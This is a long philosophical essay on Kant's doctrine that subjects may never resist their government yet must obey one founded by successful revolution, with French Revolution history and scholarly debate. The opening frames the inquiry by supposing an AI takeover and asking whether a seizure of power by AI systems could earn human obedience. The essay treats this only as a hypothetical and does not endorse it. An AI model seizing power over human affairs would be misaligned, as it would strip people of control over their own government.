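# Kant on obeying a regime founded by successful revolution, and what it implies for an AI takeover

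## What is Kant's theory of right, and why does it forbid revolution?

The Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) wrote most of his political philosophy in the 1790s, during the French Revolution. Two of his claims about revolution are hard to reconcile. In *The Philosophy of Law*, Kant denies that subjects may ever use force against their government, but he also says that if a revolution succeeds, they must obey the new government (6:323). The book is W. Hastie's 1887 translation of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). Numbers such as 6:323 give the volume and page in the Academy edition, the standard German text of Kant's works.

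An AI takeover is an event or process, sudden or slow, by which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs without the continuing authority of humans or against it. If success can turn a forbidden seizure of power into a government that subjects must obey, then an AI that seized power might seem to acquire a claim on human obedience. Kant never considered such a case, and no published work seems to apply the passage to AI, so any answer has to be inferred from what he wrote about human governments. The answer has to start with his reasons for forbidding revolution, which are based on an idea of freedom.

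### External freedom

Kant uses *Recht*, translated as Right, for the part of morality that people may enforce on one another. He limits it in three ways (6:230). Right concerns only actions that affect other people. It covers what people choose to do but not what they merely wish. It also disregards their purposes, so a shopkeeper who buys stock in a fair sale and then makes no profit on it has no complaint of Right against the seller. These limits leave only the question of whether one person's freedom of action is compatible with everyone else's. Under the universal principle of right, an action is right if it can coexist with the freedom of all others under a law that holds for everyone.

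The freedom in question is external freedom, the ability to pursue one's own purposes without being subject to another person's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* distinguishes it from the free will of Kant's theoretical works, since external freedom is threatened by other people rather than by the laws of nature. Kant calls it the only innate right, which each person has by being human (6:237). Equality comes with it, since nobody may bind me to more than I may bind them to in return.

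If a farmer, Bernd, parks a cart across his neighbor Anna's gate so that she cannot get to her field, he subjects her to his choice, and no law that held for everybody could allow that. Someone who drags the cart away uses force, but takes nothing from Bernd that he had a right to. Kant says this force is right because it hinders a hindrance to freedom (6:231). Permission to coerce is therefore part of the concept of Right itself.

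Kant does not base right on happiness. In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, he argues that people disagree too much about happiness for any common law to rest on it, and that nobody may force another person to be happy in a way that person has not chosen. Even a kind ruler who treats subjects like children and decides how they ought to be happy runs "the greatest conceivable despotism" (8:290–291).

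### Why well-meaning neighbours need a state

Suppose now that Anna and Bernd live under no government, and a flood moves the stream thirty paces into Anna's field. Anna thinks the boundary stays where the old bed ran. Bernd thinks the boundary is the stream, wherever it flows, so the strip between the two beds is now his. Neither is lying or greedy, and either rule would work as a general rule for farmers.

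Bernd puts up a fence along the water. Even if he has the better argument, Anna must now keep off the strip on his judgment alone. If she pulls the fence down, he must accept her judgment instead. On Kant's account of property, a claim to land obliges everyone else to stay off it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one person's declaration cannot create such an obligation without limiting the freedom of others one-sidedly. A holding is only provisional until a public law confirms it.

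Kant calls a condition without public law, in which each party acts on its own judgment of its rights, a state of nature. However well disposed people are in this condition, each will do what seems right and good to them, and when they disagree there is no competent judge (6:312). The argument therefore does not depend on the inclination to play the master over others, though Kant does think people can find it in themselves (6:307).

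Kant says that people who stay in this condition do no wrong to *one another*, even when they fight, because whatever one side claims the other may claim with equal title. Yet they do wrong in the highest degree by being willing to remain where no one is secure in what is theirs (6:307–308). Maliks (2023), in *Kant and the French Revolution*, reads "wrong in the highest degree" as a wrong against law itself, on which everyone's freedom depends, rather than a wrong against any particular person. So although Bernd's fence subjects Anna to his private will, which is incompatible with her freedom, he could make the same accusations against her that she makes against him.

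Anna and Bernd can each demand that the other join in leaving the state of nature. People who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to enter a civil condition, in which public laws settle what belongs to whom, courts apply those laws, and a public power enforces the courts' decisions. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had argued for leaving the state of nature because it is dangerous. Kant grounds the duty in Right, so it would hold even if life without a state were comfortable. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, describe it as a perfect duty, one that people owe to each other and may force each other to perform. Anna may compel Bernd to go to court with her, but not to accept her view of the stream.

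On their reading, Kant also came to think that we must understand real legal systems as expressions, often poor ones, of the idea of a rightful condition. A flawed legal order therefore already partly realises what morality requires. Someone who proposes to tear it down cannot treat it as mere force standing in the way.

### The general united will and the original contract

A public law about streams and boundaries will bind both Anna and Bernd, and one of them will lose land by it. For Kant, it differs from Bernd's fence because the law has to come from the united will of the people, in which all decide the same thing about each and each decides the same thing about all (6:313–314). Someone who decides for another person might wrong that person, but people cannot wrong themselves by what they decide for themselves. Kant calls the source of binding law the general united will, the idea of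 a will that includes everyone the law binds. Its opposite is a private will, the will of one party, which cannot bind others by itself, however wise or strong that party is.

The general united will is an idea, not a count of votes. Kant denied the vote to all women, and to servants and others who depend on someone else for their living, but held that the law must still respect their freedom and equality (6:314–315). He preferred elected representatives but thought that even a single ruler could represent the people by legislating from their point of view (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). It is hard to explain how a ruler whom nobody chose can speak for everybody. Elijah (2025), in *Kantian-Republicanism*, interprets the state in Kant's theory as the people's agent, so that its commands count as commands we have given ourselves. He then rejects the theory because the state's authority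 to act as our agent rests on a special kind of consent that no actual person ever gives.

Earlier writers had often treated the social contract as a historical event. Kant held that it cannot have happened, and that nobody needs to find a document before regarding the law as binding. For him, the original contract is an idea of reason that serves as a test of whether a whole people could agree to a law, and a lawgiver must make only laws that pass it (8:297). A law that reserved government to a hereditary class fails because those outside the class could not agree to it. A war tax that falls on everyone in proportion passes, even if most of the people paying it think the war unnecessary. The same tax would fail if it exempted some landowners and burdened others of the same rank.

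In the case of the stream, a whole people could agree that boundaries follow the water or that they stay put, but not that disputed strips go to whichever neighbour is of noble birth. The contract therefore rules out some laws but does not determine which of the others to adopt, so somebody has to choose. It also binds the lawgiver rather than the subject, and Kant insists that subjects do not acquire a right to enforce the test if the lawgiver misapplies it.

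### The sovereign, the head of state and the executive ruler

Readers of Kant easily confuse three roles that exist once Anna and Bernd live in a state. The sovereign is the supreme lawgiving authority, which in idea is the general united will. Kant describes the sovereign as invisible, so to speak, and as "the personified law itself" rather than an agent. An idea cannot pass a statute about streams, so it needs what Kant calls physical embodiment (6:338). The head of state is the person or body that represents the sovereign in fact and makes its authority effective. One person, a few, or all the people together may fill this role.

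The executive ruler, whom Kant calls the governor or regent, appoints magistrates and issues decrees for particular cases. He is subject to the law, and the lawgiver may depose him or reform his administration, but may not punish him. A government that both makes the laws and carries them out is despotic (6:316–317). In the boundary case, the lawgiver makes a law that boundaries follow the stream, a judge finds that the strip belongs to Bernd, and the executive ruler's officers set the boundary stones.

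Kant uses the term "head of state" inconsistently. The *Doctrine of Right* in one place identifies the head of state with the united people itself (6:315), while *Theory and Practice* uses the term for the one person whom nobody may coerce. But Kant consistently distinguishes the idea of a general united will from whoever represents it. This distinction matters because a king can die, flee, or make stupid laws without the idea changing.

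### Three arguments against a right to resist

Kant was arguing against Gottfried Achenwall, a Göttingen professor whose textbook he used for his own lectures on natural law. Achenwall allowed a people to take up arms when enduring its ruler's injustices had become more dangerous than fighting them. Maliks traces this to Achenwall's view that government rests on an actual contract, in which the people promise obedience and the ruler promises prosperity. Kant thought Achenwall was wrong to judge a question of Right by the standard of happiness and to treat the contract as a historical event (8:301–302).

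Kant's own ban has no threshold. It holds even if the head of state has broken the original contract and so, in the subjects' eyes, lost the right to make laws (8:299). Kant applies it to revolutions that his readers admired, in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain. Ludwig Heinrich Jakob, who popularised Kant's philosophy, could not believe that he meant it, as Maliks reports. The worry has lasted: Capps and Rivers observe that an absolute duty of obedience seems to contradict the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, which tells people to act only on maxims that could hold as universal law. (A maxim is the rule on which someone acts.)

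Yet Kant appeals to this very requirement. He argues that if everyone could act on the maxim of resisting when the law seems unjust, no civil constitution could exist, and people have rights only under a civil constitution (8:299). An act is permissible only if it is compatible with a rightful condition, and a maxim of resistance is not, because it makes public authority depend on someone's private choice. Maliks stresses that this argument does not depend on predicting that resistance would lead to riots. Suppose Bernd had lost his case and believed that the judge was wrong. If he and his cousins moved the stones back at night, he would be reserving for himself the right to decide when court rulings are binding, and he would have to grant Anna the same right.

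A narrower maxim, such as resisting only a government that murders its subjects, would be better and would license fewer rebellions. Kant would have to reply that someone must still judge when the maxim applies, and that outside the law this judge is always a private party. That reply is strong against Bernd and his cousins, but much weaker where the facts are not seriously disputed, because it assumes that there is still a rightful condition for the resisters to damage.

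Kant argues that a constitution cannot permit resistance without contradicting itself. A law that allowed the people to resist the supreme lawgiver would make that lawgiver no longer supreme, and would make the people sovereign over the authority to which they are subject (6:320). Kant found confirmation in Britain, whose constitution did not provide for a monarch who broke the settlement of 1688. The men who drove out James II invented the story that he had abdicated instead of claiming a right to depose him (8:303). The people cannot hold such a right secretly either, since public law has to be made public.

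France wrote a right of resistance into its Declaration of 1789 and its constitution of 1793. Maliks replies on Kant's behalf that a legal text does not settle what is morally permissible. That is fair, but Kant's argument still proves less than he wanted. It is an argument against a legal right to step outside the law. Kant also says that no article of a constitution may even allow one power in the state to restrict the supreme authority when that authority breaks the constitution (6:319). Many later constitutions allow roughly this by giving courts the power to strike down statutes. Such a court acts under public law, and nobody who obeys its ruling has rebelled. The contradiction arises only if one assumes that a single body must have final authority over everything.

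Kant's remaining argument, the most important one, concerns who decides when the people and the sovereign disagree about whether a law is tyrannical. "Neither can act as judge of his own cause," Kant writes, and a judge set over both would be a further head of state above the head of state (8:300). If that judge's decision could also be challenged, another judge would be needed, and so on without end. An appeal to dire necessity does not settle the dispute, because the ruler can make it as easily as the rebels can. Revolutionaries usually claim to speak for the people, but, as Maliks explains, Kant sees no way to identify the people's will except through a legal procedure. Without one, there are only factions, each with its own private will.

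The obvious objection is that this makes the head of state judge in his own cause. Kant accepts that the decision falls to whoever controls the enforcement of public law, because this is at least a public decision, whereas the alternative is private judgment, as in Anna and Bernd's dispute over the fence. Wonicki (2023) points out in *Kant and Revolution* that political authority exists to guarantee the freedom of individuals, but an authority that does not have to obey the law itself threatens that freedom.

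Kant's followers Johann Benjamin Erhard and Karl Heinrich Heydenreich, whom Maliks discusses, did not dispute that subjects must obey a state. They held that tyranny dissolves the state, leaving nothing to rebel against. All three of Kant's arguments presuppose a civil condition, so if this objection succeeds, none of them applies to a tyranny. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as a state, and on whether some regimes are only barbarism, Kant's term for force without freedom and law.

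The ban on resistance leaves subjects some recourse. They may complain, and Kant calls the freedom to publish criticism the only safeguard of the people's rights (8:304). A parliament may refuse some of the executive's demands, which Kant calls negative resistance (6:322). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Kant says subjects must obey in whatever does not conflict with "inner morality" (6:371), a qualification he never explained.

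### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a government legitimate may mean any of three things. The first is that it has a lawful origin, meaning it came to power in a way that the public law of the time allowed. The second is that it has authority to bind, which Elijah describes as the power to give people moral obligations and to enforce them. The third is that its laws are just, which for Kant depends on whether a whole people could agree to them.

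In Kant's theory, having one of lawful origin, authority to bind, and just laws does not guarantee having the others. A king who lawfully inherited the throne and then enacts a hereditary privilege has authority to bind his subjects, but that law is unjust. Bernd, who enforces a fair rule about streams with the help of his cousins, has a just rule but no authority. A government that came to power by revolution has an unlawful origin, but Kant says that its subjects must obey it.

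The inquiry into AI rule depends on keeping these senses apart. If Kant is right about revolutions, showing that an AI seized power unlawfully does not prove that humans may disobey it. Wise and even-handed laws would not be enough to give an AI authority either, just as a good rule about streams does not give Bernd authority.

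## What does Kant say subjects owe a government that came to power by revolution?

Kant answers in one short paragraph near the end of a long remark against resistance (6:322–323; pages 181–182 in Hastie's translation). He begins with what subjects owe the new government, then turns to the fallen monarch and to foreign states that might want to restore him.

### The duty to the new order

Kant writes that once a revolution has succeeded and there is a new constitution, "the unlawfulness of its beginning and of its institution cannot release the Subjects" from their obligation to fit into the new order as good citizens. They also may not refuse to obey honourably the authority now in power.

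Kant sets two conditions here. The revolution must have succeeded, and a new constitution must exist, so the fall of the old government is not enough. A footnote to *Theory and Practice* describes the interval when the people have destroyed the old constitution but have not yet organised a new commonwealth. There are only factions, and each wrongs the others (8:302). Subjects then have no new authority to obey. Anyone who applies the passage to an AI would have to show that both conditions hold.

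By using the word "release," Kant treats subjects as already having a duty to obey the public authority, which a bad origin does not cancel. He does not say that winning creates the duty. A few pages earlier, he similarly takes the maxim that all authority comes from God to mean that people must obey the existing lawgiving power, "be its origin what it may" (6:319). There he was warning subjects not to dig into the beginnings of their state, so a critic might suspect that the argument depends on ignorance. If nobody knows how the first king got his crown, nobody can hold it against his heirs. But after a revolution everybody knows how the government came to power, and Kant still says that subjects must obey it, even though he grants that its origin was unlawful.

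"Honourably" most naturally describes how subjects must obey. A subject who pays his taxes but secretly carries messages for conspirators does not meet that standard. But since Right covers only outward conduct, it cannot require anyone to approve of the new government.

### The fallen monarch and his foreign allies

The new government may not call the deposed monarch to account for how he ruled, still less punish him if he retires into private life. Kant explains in his footnote on dethronement (6:320–322) that whatever a sovereign did as sovereign counts as outwardly rightful, because he was the source of the laws.

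Kant allows that the monarch may prefer exile to retirement and try to regain his throne at any risk, through secret counter-revolution or with the help of other powers. In that case "his Rights remain", because the rebellion that drove him out was unjust.

Kant then asks whether other powers may form an alliance to restore the old constitution by force, either to avenge the people's crime or to remove a scandal to all states. He leaves the question to the right of nations, his theory of relations between states. But *Zum ewigen Frieden* (*Perpetual Peace*, 1795) had already rejected scandal as a ground for intervention. Its fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution or government of another (8:346). Kant argues that a people that brings great evils on itself through lawlessness sets a bad example, which warns its neighbours but does not injure them.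 He counts the article among those that apply strictly, whatever the circumstances.

Kant makes an exception for a state that has split in two, with each part claiming the whole. Such a state is in anarchy, so an outsider who helps one part is not interfering with its constitution. The exception does not cover an exile who faces a single established government. If Kant still held to the article in 1797, a deposed king could ask foreign powers for an army, but none of them could rightfully send one.

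### France in 1792 and 1793

Kant was writing with recent events in mind. On 10 August 1792, as Maliks recounts, radical factions who accused Louis XVI of plotting counter-revolution stormed the Tuileries Palace in Paris and imprisoned him. They abolished the National Assembly and proclaimed a republic. The king's trial and execution followed, although the constitution of 1791 had made him inviolable. (Kant judged the events of 1789 differently, because he thought the king himself had then handed over his power.)

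Kant was most horrified by the trial and formal execution of a monarch, which he thought worse than a monarch's murder. People may kill a deposed king because they fear he will come back and take revenge. They then make an exception for themselves to a rule they still accept, much as a thief may steal and still want laws against theft. A formal execution turns the exception into a principle. The people exist as a people in law only through the sovereign's legislation, yet they set themselves up as his rulers. Kant compares this to a state committing suicide (6:320–322).

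Kant insists that the horror at such executions is a moral feeling and does not come from imagining oneself in the victim's place. He also suspected that the people who approved of them were acting from fear, and that the court proceedings were meant to make the killing look like punishment. On Maliks's reading, Kant thought it would have been better to kill Louis without legal pretence and plead necessity as an excuse. It would have been only an excuse, since Kant denies that necessity gives anyone a right to do wrong.

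By 1797 Louis had been dead for four years, so Kant's remarks about a monarch who survives a revolution read partly as an account of how the French should have treated him. They also offer frightened revolutionaries some reassurance, because a king who lives quietly as a private citizen is less of a threat.

Kant makes no exception for regimes founded by regicides when he tells subjects to obey. He does say that the principle behind the execution would make it impossible to re-establish a state once a people had overthrown it. But he is probably objecting to the principle, which would let any later people put its own sovereign on trial, and not denying that France had a government. Maliks takes a similar view, saying that the founders built the new state on a principle that guaranteed continuing instability.

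In the 1790s the clause would have applied above all to royalists who wanted the monarchy back. This is an inference, since Kant does not name them, but he writes of secret counter-revolution and of foreign powers restoring a former constitution. A former royal officer living in Lyon in 1797 might believe that the Republic began with a crime. Kant would agree, but would still require him to pay the Republic's taxes, obey its courts, and refuse if an agent of the exiled royal family asked him to hide weapons.

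Kant does not require the new constitution to take any particular form, so the same rule would presumably oblige republicans to obey a restored king once his government was established.

### Success and right in the earlier texts

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant warns that people let an action's result influence their judgement of whether it was right, although results are uncertain and the principles of right are constant. If the Swiss, Dutch and British revolutions had failed, he says, readers of history would regard the execution of their now celebrated founders as the punishment that great political criminals deserve (8:301). Kant does not yet state a duty to obey a victorious revolution. His warning is compatible with the duty he stated four years later, because victory can determine which government subjects must obey without changing how we should judge the people who won.

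The closest parallel is in *Perpetual Peace*. Kant says that if a revolution provoked by a bad constitution unlawfully achieves one more in keeping with law, it would no longer be permissible to lead the people back to the old one. He adds that during the revolution, anyone who took part by violence or cunning would rightly have been liable to a rebel's punishment (8:372–373).

He says this while describing the "moral politician", a statesman who keeps his policy within the limits of right and works towards a better constitution by gradual reform. The passage is therefore at least partly about what people in power may do after a revolution, and Kant forbids them to reverse an improvement. He gives subjects no general instruction about obedience here.

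It also protects only a constitution that is more lawful than the one before it. In 1797 Kant drops that condition, which makes the later doctrine harsher, since subjects must obey even if the revolution has made the constitution worse. A sympathetic reader might want to restore the condition, but the wording of 1797 gives no support for this. Restoring it would also let subjects decide for themselves whether the new constitution is better, and Kant's case against resistance is largely a case against leaving such decisions to private judgement.

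### Does the fallen ruler keep a right to the throne?

Later in *Perpetual Peace*, while testing whether rebels could openly admit their intentions, Kant says that if a rebellion succeeded, the head of state would have to return to the rank of a subject. The former ruler need not fear having to answer for his past rule, but he must not begin a *Wiedererlangungsaufruhr*, a rebellion to regain his position (8:382–383). In 1797 Kant again says that a deposed monarch need not answer for his past rule, but he also says that one who works for his restoration through secret counter-revolution keeps his right. The two texts appear to contradict each other on whether a deposed ruler may try to regain power.

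One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish a monarch who stays from one who leaves. If he stays in the country as a citizen, he is a subject of the new state, and the ban on rebellion covers him like everyone else. If he goes into exile, he arguably never becomes its subject, so what he does against it is not rebellion. This reading fits the 1797 passage, which gives him that choice, better than the 1795 one, in which the fallen ruler has no choice about becoming a subject. A secret counter-revolution also needs helpers inside the country, who are subjects and may not take part, so the exile could hardly use his right without getting other people to do wrong.

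Kant denies that a state is property, which counts against reading him as saying only that injustice cannot wipe out a claim, in the way that a stolen horse still belongs to its owner. He calls a state a society of people over whom nobody but the state itself may command (8:344), and in the *Doctrine of Right* he says that the sovereign, as supreme proprietor of the land, has nothing of his own except himself (6:324). The deposed monarch has lost something more like an office, which somebody else now holds. If he still had a right to command, the state would have two heads, which Kant thinks is impossible.

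Kant says the dethroned ruler's right survives because the rebellion was unjust. This reason is also a problem, because in 1795 Kant had no doubt that dethroning a tyrant does the tyrant no wrong, even though the subjects do wrong in the highest degree by seeking their rights in this way (8:382). A rebellion can therefore be unjust without wronging the ruler, so its injustice alone does not show that he still has a claim. The reason might work for a monarch who was not a tyrant, but Kant does not restrict it to that case.

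The two texts probably do not fit together completely, and the 1795 text agrees better with the rest of Kant's theory. The difference is small for ordinary subjects. Kant mentions the exiled king's right in the same paragraph as the subjects' duty to the new authority, and nothing he says there suggests that the right weakens the duty. A loyal subject may believe that the exiled king has a just claim, but may not help him enforce it.

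### Principle or politics?

Some interpreters think Kant's politics explain his position. Maliks discusses the suspicion that Kant's account of 1789 was wishful thinking or partisan justification, citing the Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo's 1983 book *Self-Censorship and Compromise in Kant's Political Thought*. On the partisan reading, Kant was defending a party whose conclusions he shared and which had regained power by the time he wrote the *Doctrine of Right*.

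Maliks also says a later book by Losurdo makes claims similar to Christian Ferrié's. According to Ferrié, Kant legitimated revolutionary violence because he thought history naturally develops through it, and excused the regicides because they feared counter-revolution.

This kind of reading extends easily to the duty to obey a government founded by successful revolution. In 1797 such a duty helped the French Republic against its royalist enemies, while the general ban on rebellion could reassure the Prussian authorities. Kant certainly sympathized with the Revolution. Maliks mentions his reputation in Königsberg as a Jacobin and a report that, when the French declared the Republic, he said he could now go to his grave in peace.

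A wish to defend the French Republic does not explain Kant's text well, though. A friend of the Republic had no obvious reason to call its founding a crime, to say that an exiled king keeps his right, or to treat the trial of Louis as worse than murder. Fear of the Prussian authorities does not explain the text well either. A few pages later, Kant argues that the state may take back the estates of the nobility and the church once public opinion no longer supports the purposes they served, if it compensates those who lose by it (6:324–325). As Maliks notes, this amounts to a defence of some of the French assembly's most momentous policies. If Kant was afraid of the authorities, it seems odd that he published this in a monarchy.

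Maliks himself traces the ban on resistance to Kant's principles about law and private judgement. He also points out that Kant taught Achenwall's natural law theory twelve times up to 1788, so Kant did not invent his political philosophy in response to the French Revolution. Kant's teaching is weaker evidence about the origin of the duty to obey a government founded by revolution, because he published that duty only after the events in France.

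Maliks replies to Ferrié that historical explanations do not justify using force to overthrow a government. The political reading of Kant has a similar limit. Events in France very likely explain why he took up the case of a successful revolution, and perhaps also why he avoided the question of foreign intervention in 1797, but we cannot judge whether his doctrine is true from his motives for holding it.

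### What success leaves unchanged

Kant calls a successful revolution unlawful in the same sentence where he says subjects must obey the new government, and a few lines later he calls the revolution a crime.

Kant also knew how useful a duty of obedience could be to a usurper. In *Perpetual Peace*, he lists maxims of unscrupulous politicians, beginning with *fac et excusa*, act first and make excuses afterwards. Such a politician seizes some right over his own people or a neighbouring one and finds this easier to justify once it is done, especially at home, where the supreme power is also the lawgiver whom people must obey without arguing. Kant says the god of success is then his best advocate (8:374). Kant rejects this reasoning as sophistry, but he does not withdraw the duty of obedience that makes it tempting.

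Success does not make the rebels innocent either. If they lose, Kant says, they cannot complain of injustice even when they suffer the harshest punishment (8:382). If they win, he says the ruler they deposed may not be punished for his past rule, but he does not say the same of the rebels. The new government is unlikely to prosecute its own founders, but that reflects who holds power and does not clear them of what they did.

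Kant famously praised the French Revolution in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). As Maliks explains, he admired the enthusiasm of spectators who sympathised with the French attempt to create a republican constitution, and he took their reaction as evidence that human beings are capable of moral improvement. He could find their sympathy encouraging and still think that the revolutionaries did wrong.

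Finally, Kant holds that the new government's laws, like the old ones, must pass the test of the original contract to be just, and subjects may still complain when they fail it. The officer in Lyon may publish a pamphlet against the Republic's taxes, but he has to keep paying them.

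## How can an unlawful seizure of power produce a duty to obey?

The royal officer in Lyon owes taxes to a Republic that, according to Kant, began with a crime. Kant thinks the officer already had a duty to live under public law and to obey the government that maintains it. The revolution changed only which government that was. Kant therefore doesn't have to say that the crime created the duty, which would be odd because people do not usually gain a claim over others by wronging them. He never sets this out as a formal argument, so readers have to piece it together from his paragraph on revolution, his case against resistance, and an appendix he added to the *Doctrine of Right* in 1798.

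### The argument in four steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who cannot avoid affecting one another have secure rights only where a single public authority settles their disputes, so they must live under one.
2. Where such an authority exists, nobody may put private judgement in its place.
3. After a successful revolution, the new government occupies that place and the old one does not.
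4. A subject who refuses to obey the new government therefore puts private judgement in the place of law, which no subject may do.

Premises 1 and 2 also imply the ban on revolution. Before a revolution, the old government is the public authority, so subjects may not overthrow it. Once the new government has become the public authority, subjects may not overthrow it either, for the same reason. A royalist plotter in 1797 makes the same mistake as the radicals of 1792, because both act on their own view of who should rule.

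Beck (1971), in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, is uncomfortable that the reasoning that condemns every future revolution also accepts every past one that succeeded, including those of 1688, 1776 and 1789. Beck thinks that if Kant had no other grounds for his enthusiasm about France, it would amount to "time-serving dishonesty". That charge would be fair if Kant had meant the argument as praise, but the conclusion is only about obedience. It gives the officer no reason to admire the Republic, just as it would give a republican no reason to admire a restored king. Beck traces the enthusiasm to Kant's view of history as progress towards freedom under law.

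Premise 3 connects the general duty to a particular government. "Occupies" has to mean that the government actually makes and enforces law, because a government that cannot summon a witness does not settle anyone's disputes. Suppose Anna and Bernd quarrel over the stream again after a revolution, and the new government's court rules for Bernd. Anna rejects the ruling on the grounds that the exiled king would have appointed a better judge. But the king has no court that could hear the case, so in practice she is relying on her own opinion and expecting Bernd to accept it.

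Brum Torres (2018), in *Boutwerk, Balthazar Barbosa, Willaschek e os Paradoxos da Filosofia do Direito*, compares a seizure of power to a death. A death gives the heirs a right to the estate only because a law of inheritance already exists. In the same way, he argues, a seizure of power can found public law only because reason already commands people to leave the state of nature.

The comparison is imperfect, because in many legal systems a man who murders his father cannot inherit from him, whereas Kant's revolutionaries do take over the powers of the government they destroyed. The difference is probably that a court can give the father's estate to someone else. No court has the authority to give a fallen government's powers to a more deserving successor, so if the revolutionaries were denied them, usually nobody would have them.

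### Consent, benefit and protection

If the duty to obey came from consent, the officer in Lyon could object that he never swore an oath to the Republic. A defender of consent might reply that he agreed tacitly by staying in France, but he may have stayed because his house and family are there. For Kant, the duty does not depend on his agreement. Anna may compel Bernd to enter a civil condition without his consent, and nobody ever signed the original contract, which Kant uses as a test of laws.

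Kant does not base the duty to obey on the benefits a person receives from the state. He defines the welfare of a state as the closest agreement between its constitution and the principles of right, and he grants Rousseau's point that people might be happier in the state of nature, or even under a despotic government (6:318). An officer whom the Republic ruined therefore owes it no less obedience than a merchant whom it made rich.

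Hobbes held that subjects are bound for as long as the sovereign can protect them. This comes closer to Kant, since on both views a defeated king loses his claim to obedience. But Kant's argument requires a ruler who settles disputes under public law, and a ruler can protect people without doing that. A criminal gang that takes money from shopkeepers and drives off other thieves may keep them safe without ever deciding under such a law which of two shopkeepers owns a disputed cellar.

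*Sublimely Metaphysical* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, offers a rival reconstruction of Kant's view. It derives obedience to any government in power from a duty to pursue perpetual peace, which each person owes to himself. On this reading, Kant's moral and political philosophy is about reaching a goal that nature intended for human beings. Basing obedience on peace would make the duty to obey less secure than Kant wanted, because subjects of a government that kept attacking its neighbours could argue that obeying it worked against peace. The reading also fits badly with the 1798 appendix, where Kant defends obedience by arguing that a supreme power which others may resist is a contradiction.

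### The inscrutable origin of power

Kant calls the origin of the supreme power "practically inscrutable" for the people under it (6:318). "Practically" here means for the purposes of action. Subjects can know how their government came to power, as people in Lyon knew what had happened at the Tuileries, but they may not treat that knowledge as a reason to refuse obedience.

His reason is that a people can judge with legal force only if a common lawgiving will already unites it. If the inhabitants of Lyon met in the square and voted that the Republic had no title to rule, they would only be private persons who shared an opinion. To judge as a people, they would need a public procedure, and the existing supreme power controls all such procedures, so any judgment that counted as the people's would be the government's own judgment of its title to rule.

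Political writers of the time disputed whether a real contract of subjection came before government, or whether power came first and law followed. Kant says that such questions are either pointless or dangerous to the state when people already live under law. A subject who investigated the state's origin and resisted because of what he found could rightfully be punished, outlawed or put to death.

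Kant narrows the prohibition in the appendix. It rules out inquiry into how a government obtained its power "at least with any view to undermining it" (6:372), so people may still reason about the matter. A historian in Lyon could publish an account of August 1792, but a royalist could not publish the same account with an appeal to withhold taxes. Kant's wording makes the difference depend on the writer's purpose, which is surprising because he says that Right disregards purposes. A court could avoid this problem by looking at what the text urges readers to do.

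In the same spirit, Kant reads the old maxim that all authority comes from God as stating a duty of obedience, which he calls a principle of practical reason, and not as describing how any constitution began (6:319). When a law is so inviolable that suspending it even for a moment is a crime, people picture it as coming from a lawgiver who can do no wrong. As Beck puts it, it is *as though* the sovereign held his authority from God, although he probably got it by force.

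On Kant's reading, the maxim supports whoever currently makes the laws, so in 1797 it supported the Republic, and royalists could not use it to defend the Bourbons' claim. If God had literally chosen the Bourbons, a revolution could not cancel the appointment, and the officer would still owe them obedience.

Kant's discussion of property in the same appendix suggests that a usurper's power does not become rightful with age. He dismisses as absurd the idea that a wrong could become a right merely by lasting long enough. Long possession of a field is protected because the law cannot require the holder to prove his title back through every earlier owner, and a claimant who gave no public sign of ownership for years loses his place in that chain (Hastie, pages 245–247). Kant does not extend this argument to governments, and the parallel is imperfect because an exiled king usually asserts his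 claim publicly. But in both cases, public law can secure someone's position without declaring that he acquired it rightfully.

### Bouterwek's objection

The philosopher Friedrich Bouterwek reviewed the *Doctrine of Right* in a Göttingen journal in 1797. He considered the book a real gain for its subject, but found one claim the most paradoxical of all paradoxical propositions. As Brum Torres quotes him, Bouterwek could not accept that the mere idea of sovereignty should oblige him to obey anyone who had set himself up as his master, without asking who gave that person the right to command (6:371). He had no space to say more, so Kant had to work out what the objection was.

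Kant found two complaints against him in the sentence. The first was that he had based a right on a fact, the taking of power. The second was that he had claimed a mere idea could oblige someone to obey a ruler without first examining the ruler's title.

Brum Torres thinks Kant's summary gives too little attention to a distinction the objection depends on. Someone can accept that there must be a sovereign and still ask why it must be this man. Passengers who agree that their ship needs a captain have not thereby agreed to obey a passenger who locked the captain in the hold. On Brum Torres's reading, Kant accepts the harsher claim that people must obey whoever in fact holds uncontested power, however he got it. Brum Torres calls commentators who shy away from this claim sentimental.

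### Kant's reply

Kant begins his reply without conceding anything. He says that "Obey the authority which has power over you" is a categorical imperative, except in whatever conflicts with morality.

He then distinguishes facts, which people meet in experience, from ideas, which only reason can form and which nothing in experience fully matches. A perfect constitution is such an idea. Kant calls it a thing in itself, his term for something considered apart from how it appears to us. An actual people united by laws under a supreme power is the appearance of that idea in the world. Just as a lopsided drawing of a circle is still a drawing of a circle, such a people still has a legal constitution, even if that constitution has great defects and coarse errors.

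The distinction between idea and appearance gave Kant an answer to August Wilhelm Rehberg, who, as Beck reports, had replied to him in 1793 that premises like his lead to revolution. Rehberg argued that if only a constitution that meets the standard of reason is valid, then no existing constitution is valid, and people may and even must destroy those that violate reason's first requirements. But under Kant's distinction, every actual state falls short of the idea, so falling short cannot be enough to deprive a state of authority.

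Capps and Rivers also argue that we have to presuppose the idea to recognise anything we observe as law. Suppose a man in a robe speaks and Bernd hands over a strip of land. An observer who considered only behaviour would see one man giving way to another. The observer can recognise a court ruling only by understanding the scene as part of a public arrangement for settling rights.

Kant argues that a constitution's defects give the people no right to resist. If they used force against it, they would replace the lawmaking that establishes all rights with force, producing a supreme will that destroys itself. He holds that defects must be removed by reform. If subjects could act on their private will instead, a good constitution could come about only by blind accident. Beck adds that Kant puts the strict duty to obey established law before the duty to help humanity progress, which leaves people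 room to choose how they fulfil it.

In the last part of his reply, Kant says that a people has no united will by nature and that its subjection to a single sovereign will is a fact that must have a beginning. Hastie translates this beginning as the "institution of a supreme power", while the Portuguese translation that Brum Torres quotes has the taking of supreme power. On the Portuguese version, Kant is telling Bouterwek that all public law begins with the kind of fact Bouterwek finds scandalous.

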